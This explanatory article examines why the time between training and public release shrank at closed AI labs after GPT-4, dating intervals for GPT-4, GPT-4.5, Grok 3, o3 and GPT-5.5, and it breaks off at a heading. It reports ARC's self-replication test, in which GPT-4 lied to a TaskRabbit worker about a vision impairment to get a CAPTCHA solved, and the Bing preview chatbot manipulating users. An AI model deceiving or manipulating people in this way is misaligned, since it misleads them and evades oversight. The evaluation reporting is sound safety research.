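# Why the Time Between Training and Release Shrank at Closed AI Labs After GPT-4

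## What does the time between training and release measure?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the companies that build them are closed labs, which sell access through apps and programming interfaces but don't release the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Outsiders therefore usually learn of a model on the day it launches, when it has already existed inside the company for some time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Several models from closed labs since then have reportedly launched only weeks after training ended.

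Several explanations could account for the shorter time between training and release, but they are hard to test because "finished training" has no fixed meaning. A lab can truthfully give more than one date for the same model, and those dates can be months apart.

### From raw training to general release

A lab first gathers and cleans very large amounts of text, images and audio. In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns from this data to predict, for instance, the next word of a passage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

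Post-training turns the base model into something people would pay for. Staff train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic graders score the model's outputs and training adjusts the model to score higher. Automatic graders work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining but much more labour. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so the two overlap for most of the stage.

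Along the way the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one point in training. Some become separate versions, such as a "helpful-only" version that testers use to see what the model can do without safeguards. The lab then chooses which checkpoint to release. Safety testing is also concentrated in this late period. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that most of its effective testing and safety work came after pretraining, because filtering the training data cannot deal with harms that depend on context. Red teamers inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave, while engineers add the parts that surround it in a product, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests.

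Developers often start using a model well before they release it to the public. Anthropic describes one such case in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports the model's safety tests and safeguards. Early signs during training pointed to a very capable model, so the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of that kind, before it let staff use an early version widely. That internal deployment began on 24 February 2026. Most of the published tests were run on a later copy, the "final snapshot". Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In April, Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

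The model's release in April was limited. Anthropic wrote in the same document that it had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners" and, in a footnote, that "the model has not been released". Both statements are accurate, since the first refers to limited access and the second to general release. Many models now launch in stages, first to selected users and later to a wider group, with general release coming when any customer can sign up. Training may continue even after that, since developers often keep fine-tuning a model that is already on sale.

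### Four clocks

"Finished training" usually means either that the pretraining run has ended or that the final checkpoint has been saved. OpenAI's use of the phrase for GPT-4 does not fit either meaning perfectly. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model finished training in August 2022 and that OpenAI had been testing and "iteratively improving" it since then, so August cannot be the date of the final checkpoint.

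The time to release can also be counted from the day the lab's staff begin to use the model for practical work, or from the day the first outside tester gets access. All four counts end at public release. Internal use and outside testing can both begin while training is still under way, so strictly speaking only the counts from the end of pretraining and from the final checkpoint are pre-release intervals.

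An invented model, Heron, shows how much the different ways of measuring this time can disagree. Heron's pretraining run ends on 14 January 2025. Engineers then start post-training, and on 20 May they have a checkpoint good enough for colleagues to write code with. On 24 June the lab gives a newer checkpoint to an outside testing group. The testers find that Heron gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question, so the lab runs one more round of reinforcement learning to correct this and saves the final checkpoint on 1 July. Heron goes on general sale on 15 July.

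| The clock starts when | Date | Weeks to release on 15 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| the pretraining run ends | 14 January | 26 |
| staff begin practical use | 20 May | 8 |
| the first outside tester gets access | 24 June | 3 |
| the lab saves the final checkpoint | 1 July | 2 |

One journalist could report that Heron took six months to reach the public and another that it took two weeks, and both would be right. If the first figure came from 2023 and the second from 2025, a reader might mistake the difference for a dramatic speed-up.

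The final-checkpoint clock is the easiest to shorten by accident. Suppose the lab trains Heron for one more week, saves a new final checkpoint on 8 July and keeps its launch date. This clock drops from two weeks to one, although the other three don't change and nobody has worked any faster. The tester clock gives only an upper limit on the testing window, the number of days a tester actually had the model. If the outside group lost access on 4 July, its window was ten days, and for most of those days it was examining a version that the lab did not ship.

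The intervals also depend on which date counts as the release. If the lab had given Heron to a few partner companies on 8 July, counting to that date would shorten every interval by a week. That would barely change the 26-week interval, but it would halve the final-checkpoint interval.

First internal deployment is the hardest date to pin down. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for models that do "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. They include models that customers can also use, whereas earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. When measuring the time to public release, it makes sense to start from the model's first practical work, such as writing training code, rather than from when a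 researcher first asks a checkpoint a few questions to see how training is going. Some cases will be borderline, which matters legally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the blurred line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" among the gaps that let working internal systems escape oversight.

Public release is usually the only one of these dates that an outsider can check. When Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, estimated how long AI chips stay in use for frontier training, it had no reliable dates for the end of training. It used publication dates instead and warned that publication often comes "weeks or months" after training ends. Outsiders learn the other dates from labs, testers or leaks, and a claim that the wait shrank means little unless both waits were measured the same way.

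### Release cadence and knowledge cutoffs

Two quantities are easier to find than the pre-release interval and easy to confuse with it. One is release cadence, the time between one public release and the next. A lab that works on several models at once can release one every month even if each reaches the public half a year after pretraining, while a lab that releases one model a year might do so two weeks after the final checkpoint. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a site with summaries of its models, lists a release date of September 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and October 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These dates show a fast cadence, but not when any of the three models finished pretraining.

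The other is the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data stops. Using it in place of the end of training would greatly overstate GPT-4's wait for release, though many labs publish it and few publish anything closer. Most of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, according to the survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), eleven months before OpenAI says training finished. Counting from the cutoff gives a wait of about eighteen months instead of about seven.

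Some models also have more than one cutoff. Anthropic distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a later "training data cutoff". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are January and July 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that Nvidia dates the pretraining data of its Nemotron 3 Ultra to September 2025 and the post-training data to May 2026. It found no stated cutoff for several large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot.

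Different models can also share a training data cutoff. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists data up to August 2025 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The models in Anthropic's autumn 2026 line-up share a cutoff of June 2026. If the wait were measured from that date, Haiku 5.5 would seem to have waited a month longer than Opus 5.5, simply because it launched a month later.

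Published cutoffs can also be a poor guide to what a model learned. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers abruptly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, had drops at February 2023 and December 2024, which the researchers think may reflect separate training phases. For gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published, they list a declared cutoff of July 2024 but found the drop at September 2023. When asked directly for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. The method can mislead because developers train some models to refuse questions about recent events, whether or not the training data covered them.

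The time from a model's data cutoff to its release is an upper limit on the time between its final checkpoint and release, because a lab cannot save that checkpoint before the latest data used to train it exists. Opus 5.5 has data up to June 2026 and was released in September, so its final checkpoint was saved at most four months before release. The limit may not hold for the end of pretraining, since the newest data may have been added during post-training.

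### Why the interval matters for safety

A short interval leaves less time to find dangerous abilities, fix them and check that the fixes worked, because most testing happens after pretraining. A long interval also carries risks, because the lab holds and uses a strong model that nobody outside can examine. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, names three in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*: thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals its makers never intended while it works on their systems. Tests timed to the public launch do little about these risks, although METR still considers such tests probably necessary. Holding a model back also does not slow the lab's next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that internal use lies "upstream" of release, since a company can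 use its best unreleased system to speed up work on the successor.

Researchers in the field disagree about how much labs will hold back. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere, and asked whether companies would publicly deploy models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected the labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public deployment. The rest thought it would depend on the company, on government or on what exactly the lab put on sale. (The abstract has a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a looser expectation: that systems with advanced coding or research abilities will increasingly be reserved for companies and governments.)

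The most common reason for expecting secrecy, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that release would help competitors. Ten mentioned computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run the lab's own research. The main reason for expecting release was money, also mentioned in ten interviews. "Holding a model back is expensive", said one startup founder, because labs must keep raising funds and showing revenue growth. An academic described a middle course in which a lab trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train cheaper ones for sale. That would make the time between training and release harder to interpret, because the public would see only the cheaper models' release dates, while the lab would have been using the large model for longer.

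These forecasts come from a small group. The researchers invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of them recruited through personal networks and referrals. An AI model sorted their answers into the categories behind the headline count. In one real case since then, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because, it said, the model's hacking abilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands. That reason is closer to the security worry, which came up in only six interviews, than to the fear of helping rivals.

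### Four explanations and the evidence for each

Four causes could account for shorter waits after GPT-4, and more than one may have operated at once.

- **Faster post-training** would gain support from records of comparable models in which the work between the end of pretraining and the final checkpoint took fewer weeks than before.
- **Continuous release pipelines**, in which a lab keeps training and ships a checkpoint every so often, would gain support from successive releases built on one base model, with short waits after the final checkpoint and long ones after pretraining.
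- **Competition** would gain support from internal messages, staff testimony or changed launch plans showing that a lab brought a release forward because of a rival.
- **Reduced testing** would gain support from testers' own accounts of shorter testing windows, or from fewer completed tests, for models at least as risky as their predecessors.

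## What happened between GPT-4's training and its launch?

Most of what outsiders know about the time between GPT-4's training and launch comes from two documents OpenAI published with the model, the launch post *GPT-4* and a long safety report, *GPT-4 System Card*. They are fairly reliable on dates, which OpenAI had little reason to distort, but less reliable on the company's motives.

### From August to March

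OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It eventually worked with more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI warned that its choice of experts had probably influenced what they looked for.

Experts attacked early versions of the model in repeated rounds and reported what they could get it to produce. After each round, OpenAI retrained the model or changed the safeguards around it. For instance, after experts tested the model on dangerous chemistry, the company collected extra training data to teach it to refuse requests for recipes for dangerous chemicals.

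The GPT-4 system card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI fine-tuned "GPT-4-early" to follow instructions, with few safety measures, and "GPT-4-launch" to be more helpful and less harmful. The comparison leaves out the base model because expert testers had found it too hard to use. GPT-4-early gave dangerous answers that GPT-4-launch refused to give, but the early model could also be too cautious. When asked where to buy cheap cigarettes, an early version declined to help, while a later one warned against smoking and suggested discount shops.

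OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. It had tested several similar versions in the preceding weeks, but four days left little time to retrain and retest the model if the final tests found a serious problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, ran an outside test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. It examined whether this system, given a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server.

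In the best-known episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, but the test had two large gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model for the tasks, which might have improved its performance. Even with seven months between training and launch, ARC also never had access to the version that OpenAI shipped, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged both gaps and wrote that ARC would need to close them before anyone could reliably judge the launch version.

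### How long was the interval?

OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 but did not give the day. The model launched on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later, or about seven months.

Pretraining almost certainly ended in August, but the final checkpoint came months later. To reduce GPT-4's factual errors, OpenAI trained it partly on real ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. ChatGPT did not open to the public until 30 November 2022, so the released model must be newer than that.

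This also gives rough limits for the final-checkpoint clock. OpenAI must have saved the final checkpoint between 30 November, 104 days before release, and 10 March, when it tested the launch version. The other two clocks are harder to estimate. OpenAI said in the launch post that its staff had been using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, but not when they started. It also didn't give the date the first outside expert got access.

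| The clock starts when | What OpenAI disclosed | Days to release on 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| pretraining ends | August 2022 | 195 to 225 |
| staff begin practical use | that it happened, without a date | unknown |
| the first outside tester gets access | recruiting began in August 2022 | probably 225 at most |
| the lab saves the final checkpoint | enough to place it between 30 November and 10 March | 4 to 104 |

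Measured from the final checkpoint, the gap before GPT-4's launch may have been anywhere from less than a week to three months (last row). Even three months is about half the commonly cited figure.

The launch date is fairly firm, although the release was staged. On 14 March, ChatGPT Plus subscribers got the model with a usage cap, and developers could join a waitlist for the API. OpenAI announced image input the same day but gave it to only one partner.

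### Six months or eight?

Two other figures for the wait, six months and eight months, both come from OpenAI. In its launch post, OpenAI said it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", that is, training it to behave as intended. On its product page for the model, it said it had spent the six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". The eight-month figure comes from a passage in the system card about competition between AI developers. In readers' copies of that passage from around the time of the launch, OpenAI says it spent eight months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching GPT-4. In later copies of the card, the same sentence has six months.

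The footnotes suggest that OpenAI revised the text and that the readers had copied it correctly. In the eight-month version, footnote 25 is attached to the word "forecasters" in the next sentence. In the six-month version, that footnote is number 26, and a new footnote 25 reads, "We began certain safety workstreams even earlier such as safety testing of earlier checkpoints." So OpenAI seems to have added the new footnote when it changed the number of months. It certainly kept editing the card after the launch, because the copy on its website discusses DALL-E 3, an image generator that came out later in 2023.

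Neither number measures the time from the end of training to release. Eight months before 14 March 2023 is mid-July 2022, before GPT-4 had finished training. The eight-month figure could be right if OpenAI counted tests on earlier checkpoints, which the new footnote mentions. It could also come from counting calendar months, since August through March is eight. Either way, it supports the claim that safety work on GPT-4 began by the end of training, and perhaps earlier.

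Six months before launch is mid-September, which fits a period of concentrated post-training that started a few weeks after pretraining ended. But in the same card, OpenAI dated its preparations for a safer launch to "early August", a little over seven months before release, so the six-month figure may have been rounded down. The launch post gives an even earlier start. In it, OpenAI said that it had worked on GPT-4's safety "from the beginning of training", and it counted filtering the pretraining data as part of that work.

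The six-month figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long OpenAI spent on alignment training, and the eight-month figure is a looser estimate of how long it spent on everything it called safety work. Neither measures how long a finished GPT-4 waited for release, because OpenAI was still training the model for much of that time.

### Safety work and product work

OpenAI did not publish how much of the wait went into making GPT-4 safe and how much into making it usable. Its description of the training suggests that an exact breakdown may not exist.

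GPT-4 needed some post-training regardless of how OpenAI judged its risks. OpenAI wrote that the model's raw ability came mostly from pretraining, but that the base model needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". Later training with human feedback made the model do what users asked. It did not raise the model's exam scores and would have lowered them without deliberate effort to prevent it.

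The same stage of training also taught the model to refuse. OpenAI used contractors' rankings of GPT-4's outputs to train a reward model, which predicted the answers people would prefer and supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. On some prompts, an automatic grader, itself a copy of GPT-4, added another score. It checked each answer against a written rubric and could reward the model for refusing a harmful request or for not refusing a harmless one. As the cigarette example shows, refusing a harmless request makes the product worse without protecting anyone, so training the model not to do it is both safety tuning and product work.

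Work on factual accuracy is just as hard to classify. OpenAI listed invented facts among its safety concerns because users may come to trust a model that is usually right, but any company selling a chatbot would want fewer of them. This work raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, to about 60%, from about 30% for an earlier version.

OpenAI's other published results show less about how much the extra months improved GPT-4. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also reported that people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of a GPT-3.5 model on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. Both results compare GPT-4 with an older, weaker model, so they mix the effect of post-training with that of better pretraining.

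Expert red teaming, ARC's replication test and the systems for detecting abuse were clearly safety work. Improving the model's handling of long documents, which was still unfinished at launch, and finding enough computing power to serve customers were clearly product work. OpenAI warned on launch day that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained", so a shortage of chips may have affected the date, although the company did not say so.

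### ChatGPT and Bing

OpenAI says it used the time to make a powerful model safer. A more sceptical reading is that the company released its products in the order that suited it, and safety testing filled whatever time this left. Two events during the wait are relevant to this disagreement.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about fifteen weeks before GPT-4. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had not previously announced (AIwire, 2022). OpenAI therefore launched a weaker model publicly while it had a stronger one in-house. A cautious company might do this to learn how people misuse a chatbot before giving them a better one. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on feedback from ChatGPT's users and wrote that it had used lessons from ChatGPT to align the model.

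OpenAI may also have launched ChatGPT before GPT-4 because ChatGPT was ready and the company saw no reason to wait. It did not explain the order in the launch post. OpenAI did learn from ChatGPT's users, but that doesn't prove it launched ChatGPT for that purpose.

Microsoft's Bing is harder to reconcile with the cautious reading. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, confirmed that the chatbot in its search engine had been running on GPT-4 all along. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that anyone who had used the preview in the past five weeks had tried "an early version of this powerful model", according to GeekWire. Windows Central's *GPT-4 was just announced, and Microsoft confirmed that it powers the new Bing* gives "six weeks" in its text of the statement. Five weeks fits better, because the preview opened in February and five weeks before the launch was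 7 February.

Fortune (2023) reported that during that preview, the chatbot sometimes insisted that false information was correct, got into arguments, and tried to seduce users into leaving their spouses. Microsoft tried several ways to curb this behavior.

If the Bing preview counts as GPT-4's release, the model came out 160 to 190 days after pretraining ended. Members of the public were using a version of GPT-4 through Bing more than a month before OpenAI ran its adversarial tests on the launch version. This suggests that unfinished safety work was not the only thing delaying OpenAI's own launch.

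The Bing chatbot was a preview, running a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had customised for search, and Microsoft did not open it to everyone until the week of GPT-4's launch. Its misbehaviour could be evidence that OpenAI's last few weeks of work helped, since it showed how a less finished GPT-4 behaved in public. Nobody outside the two companies knows how close the Bing version was to GPT-4-launch, or how much of the trouble came from Microsoft's own changes.

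The evidence suggests that OpenAI did a great deal of safety work during the wait, but that this work alone did not set the launch date. By early February, GPT-4 was usable enough to run a search engine's chatbot. OpenAI seems to have had more choice about when to launch in the five weeks after that than at any earlier point in the wait.

### The forecasters and a further six months

Beyond the need for testing, OpenAI gave another reason for the long preparation, which it called acceleration risk. It was worried that a striking release could push developers to race each other, lower their safety standards and bring more powerful AI sooner.

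OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to GPT-4's launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI said recent launches had taught it that keeping quiet has limited effect when a model offers new abilities that anyone can use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced as a public demonstration, is the obvious example. OpenAI gave no such reason for doubting that a delay would help. Readers of the system card noticed the omission at the time, and one guessed that OpenAI thought it had already waited long enough that another six months would add little.

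The exercise is limited evidence because OpenAI called its methods experimental and did not say how large a reduction the forecasters expected or which launch date the "further six months" started from. If the forecasters were working from a planned date in early 2023, the delay would have moved GPT-4's launch to the summer or autumn of that year, about a year after training ended. If the planned date was much earlier, OpenAI may already have followed part of their advice.

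The exercise shows that people OpenAI chose for their accuracy had told it that a longer wait would ease competition, but it launched GPT-4 in March anyway. A separate evaluation also found that GPT-4 was most likely to affect international stability by raising demand for competing products in other countries.

### Is GPT-4 a fair baseline?

Comparisons with later models usually start from the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch. If that wait was unusually long, a return to shorter ones would need no special explanation. The best check is how long OpenAI waited to release its previous model.

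When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, it wrote that the chatbot's underlying model came from a series that "finished training in early 2022". The GPT-4 launch post is consistent with this, since OpenAI wrote there that it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago" as a test run for the computing system it had built for GPT-4. If "early 2022" means January to March, ChatGPT came out eight to eleven months after training finished, a longer wait than GPT-4's.

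GPT-3.5 is an imperfect comparison. It was a family of models for different tasks, and some of them may have reached paying developers earlier under other names, which would mean the first release came sooner. It was also a test run, so it is a poor guide to how fast a lab can ship a model it always meant to sell. Still, GPT-4 was not the only model with a gap of more than half a year between pretraining and a mass-market product.

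Anthropic's first Claude might be a third example. According to press reports, it was ready in the summer of 2022, but the company held it back until the following year. If so, it waited about as long as GPT-4, and because of a decision rather than unfinished work. But there is no public chronology like GPT-4's to check the summer date against, so this example is only weak evidence for the pattern.

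GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable example of how long OpenAI took in 2022, as long as later models are also timed from the end of pretraining. It is a poor comparison for reports that a later model launched within weeks of its final checkpoint, because GPT-4 itself launched at most 104 days after its final checkpoint, and possibly less than three weeks after.

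## How long were the intervals for models released from 2024 to early 2026?

Outsiders can measure the interval for GPT-4 because the end of its pretraining and its release both have public dates. For later models, usually only the release date is public. The list below has 26 major releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, between January 2024 and April 2026. Only three of them have a usable public date for the end of pretraining.

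| Lab | Major releases | End of pretraining reported for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | none |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | none |
| xAI | Grok 2, Grok 3, Grok 4 | Grok 3 |

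Others might choose a slightly different list. This one leaves out small models, coding variants and several minor updates, most of which would also be undated. For the other 23, no firm date for the end of pretraining seems to be public, although people sometimes use the date of a preview for one of them, OpenAI's o3.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 waited longest of the three. OpenAI's staff called it Orion, and the company launched it under its public name on 27 February 2025.

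OpenAI did not announce when Orion's training ended, but two news organisations dated it to September 2024. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI will reportedly unleash next-gen Orion AI model this December* relays a report by The Verge, whose source said OpenAI researchers held a happy hour that month to celebrate the end of training. Bloomberg, in a story republished as NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, wrote that OpenAI finished "an initial round of training" that September. These dates are consistent with a report by The Information, quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, that OpenAI was still training Orion in May 2024.

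The "initial round" was most likely pretraining, because one of Bloomberg's sources said months of post-training followed it. Counting from September, GPT-4.5 took 150 to 179 days to reach the public, which is 16 to 75 days less than GPT-4 took, measured the same way.

OpenAI may have planned an earlier release. The Verge reported that OpenAI was aiming for December and that engineers at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, were preparing for a launch as early as November. A December launch would have made the interval two to four months.

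According to Bloomberg's sources, Orion did badly in late summer on coding questions it had not seen in training, partly because OpenAI lacked enough code to train it on. They considered it a smaller step up from OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. By November it had been in post-training for months and still fell short of OpenAI's standard for release. One person correctly predicted that it would not come out until early the next year.

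A shortage of chips may have added to the delay. Altman told Reddit users that autumn that "we can't ship as many things in parallel as we'd like to", and that the company faced hard decisions about how to use its computing power. None of the people Bloomberg cited blamed safety testing. OpenAI therefore seems to have spent most of GPT-4.5's five or six months trying to rescue an expensive model, so the interval is weak evidence that it was still testing as slowly as it had in 2022.

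### Grok 3

Grok 3 came out on 17 February 2025, ten days before GPT-4.5, and its wait between pretraining and release was much shorter than GPT-4.5's. Musk had announced on X that "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). The blogger Junge dated the end of pretraining to early January in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*.

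If "early January" means the first ten days of the month, Grok 3 was released 38 to 47 days after pretraining ended. This is the best documented of the three intervals, because the starting date comes from the company and Musk announced the end of pretraining before the launch. His forecast of the release date was less accurate. On 13 February he told a conference in Dubai that the public would see Grok 3 in a matter of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025), but it launched four days later.

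xAI did not treat the model as finished, however. Junge noted that it had been receiving daily improvements since pretraining ended, and that the company planned to publish the weights of Grok 2 once Grok 3 was "stable and mature". An "early version" had already earned a high score on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from unnamed models, so some members of the public had probably used Grok 3 before they could know what it was.

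A lab that changes its model every day hardly has a final checkpoint. The version that xAI launched may have been only a day or two old, and it would have been out of date within a week. A company willing to launch a model in that state can shorten the wait by leaving more of the work until after the launch, without doing any of it faster. OpenAI seems to have held Orion back until it was closer to the standard the company wanted, so some of the difference between the two companies' waits comes from how finished a model each was willing to launch.

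### Was the o3 of April 2025 the o3 of December 2024?

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a model of that name on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. o3 is one of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The dates make it look as though a finished model waited almost four months for release.

It was not the same model. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a test of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, had tested the December version and helped to present it. When the public version came out, OpenAI told the group that it was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) has a list of the differences:

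- The December model handled only text, while the April model could also take in images.
- OpenAI had fine-tuned the April model for chat and for use in products.
- Customers could not get as much computing power per question as ARC Prize had used in December.
- OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the December model's training, but did not train the April model directly on it.

The scores were also far apart. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the December model scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing power. The April model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. Its high setting didn't return answers to most tasks, so ARC Prize left it off the leaderboard. These scores don't show how much of the drop came from the new model and how much from the smaller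 computing budget or the missing training examples.

The 117 days are therefore the time between a demonstration and a product, which is not a pre-release interval on any of the four clocks. The released o3 certainly went through more training after the December demonstration, so its final checkpoint must be newer, and its wait on that clock was shorter than 117 days. OpenAI wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside it, that outside testers received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, but the company did not date any of them. (The date printed on the web copy of the card is 1 March 2024, more than a year before either model came out, so even official dates need checking.)

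The end of pretraining is even harder to date. OpenAI wrote that it trains these models with large-scale reinforcement learning, which it applies to an existing base model. It did not name o3's base model, but if that model was older, the time from the end of pretraining to release could have been much longer than four months.

### GPT-5.5, or "Spud"

The most striking case is GPT-5.5, which seems to have gone from the end of pretraining to public release in a month. On 24 March 2026, The Information reported on an internal memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, he expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks" and was closing the company's video app, Sora, partly to free up computing capacity for it. GPT-5.5 launched on 23 April, 30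 days after the report. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* and Kantrowitz's (2026) *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* both identify it as Spud.

Thirty days is very little time for the work that follows pretraining. OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman said in a podcast interview shortly before the launch that a new base model still has to go through reinforcement learning and a final round of post-training (transcribed in Versolexis' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He called Spud "a new base" and "a new pre-train", which rules out GPT-5.5 being a light update of GPT-5.4.

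When the model launched on 23 April, one commenter on an AI forum argued that it was unlikely to be Spud if Spud had only just finished pretraining on 24 March. The commenter reasoned that either Spud was a bigger model that OpenAI had not yet released, or the reporting was misleading because pretraining had ended earlier than people thought or something other than pretraining had just ended.

The commenter also drew on GPT-5.5's price and a remark by Altman. OpenAI charged developers $5 for each million tokens (pieces of words) that GPT-5.5 read and $30 for each million it wrote. That was close to the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and far below the $25 and $125 that Anthropic charged for Claude Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5 was probably not the giant model some people expected Spud to be. On 11 March, Altman said that OpenAI was training what he hoped would be "the best model in the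 world" at its data centre in Abilene, Texas. The commenter thought that a model of GPT-5.5's likely size would need the newest Nvidia hardware there for its reinforcement learning, and that Altman was describing that stage of training. If so, pretraining was over by 11 March and the wait until release was at least 43 days.

Brockman then confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud, which left only the possibility that the date was misleading. In that case, the same commenter suspected both that pretraining had ended somewhat before 24 March and that OpenAI had rushed its evaluations somewhat.

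The wording of the leak allows for an earlier date. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* quotes The Information as reporting that the company "has finished pretraining 'Spud'". That sentence gives no date, and it would still be true a month after pretraining ended. So 24 March is the latest that pretraining could have ended, and 30 days is the shortest the wait could have been.

Outside use of the model also suggests an earlier date. Axios reported that some Nvidia employees had tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before the launch. If "several" means at least three, they had it by 2 April. If pretraining ended on 24 March, OpenAI had at most nine days to turn the base model into one that Nvidia's staff could use for real work. It could have done this by preparing its post-training on earlier checkpoints, but it is simpler to suppose that pretraining ended well before Altman told the company about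 it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card also contains an error that has attracted attention. In one version, the verdict on whether the model could speed up AI research names "GPT-5.4 Thinking" instead of GPT-5.5, apparently because someone copied the older text without changing the name. The error suggests that OpenAI wrote the document in a hurry, but it is weak evidence about the tests, since the results for GPT-5.5 appear right below.

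The wait for GPT-5.5 could have been longer than 30 days, but it is hard to believe, though possible, that it was as long as the wait for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 would have had to finish pretraining by 10 October 2025 to match GPT-4's shortest possible wait of 195 days, or by 24 November to match GPT-4.5's shortest possible wait of 150 days. Either way, Altman would have been presenting news at least four months old in a memo about things "moving faster than many of us expected". A wait of one to three months fits the evidence better, though the upper end is a guess.

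### Claude and Gemini

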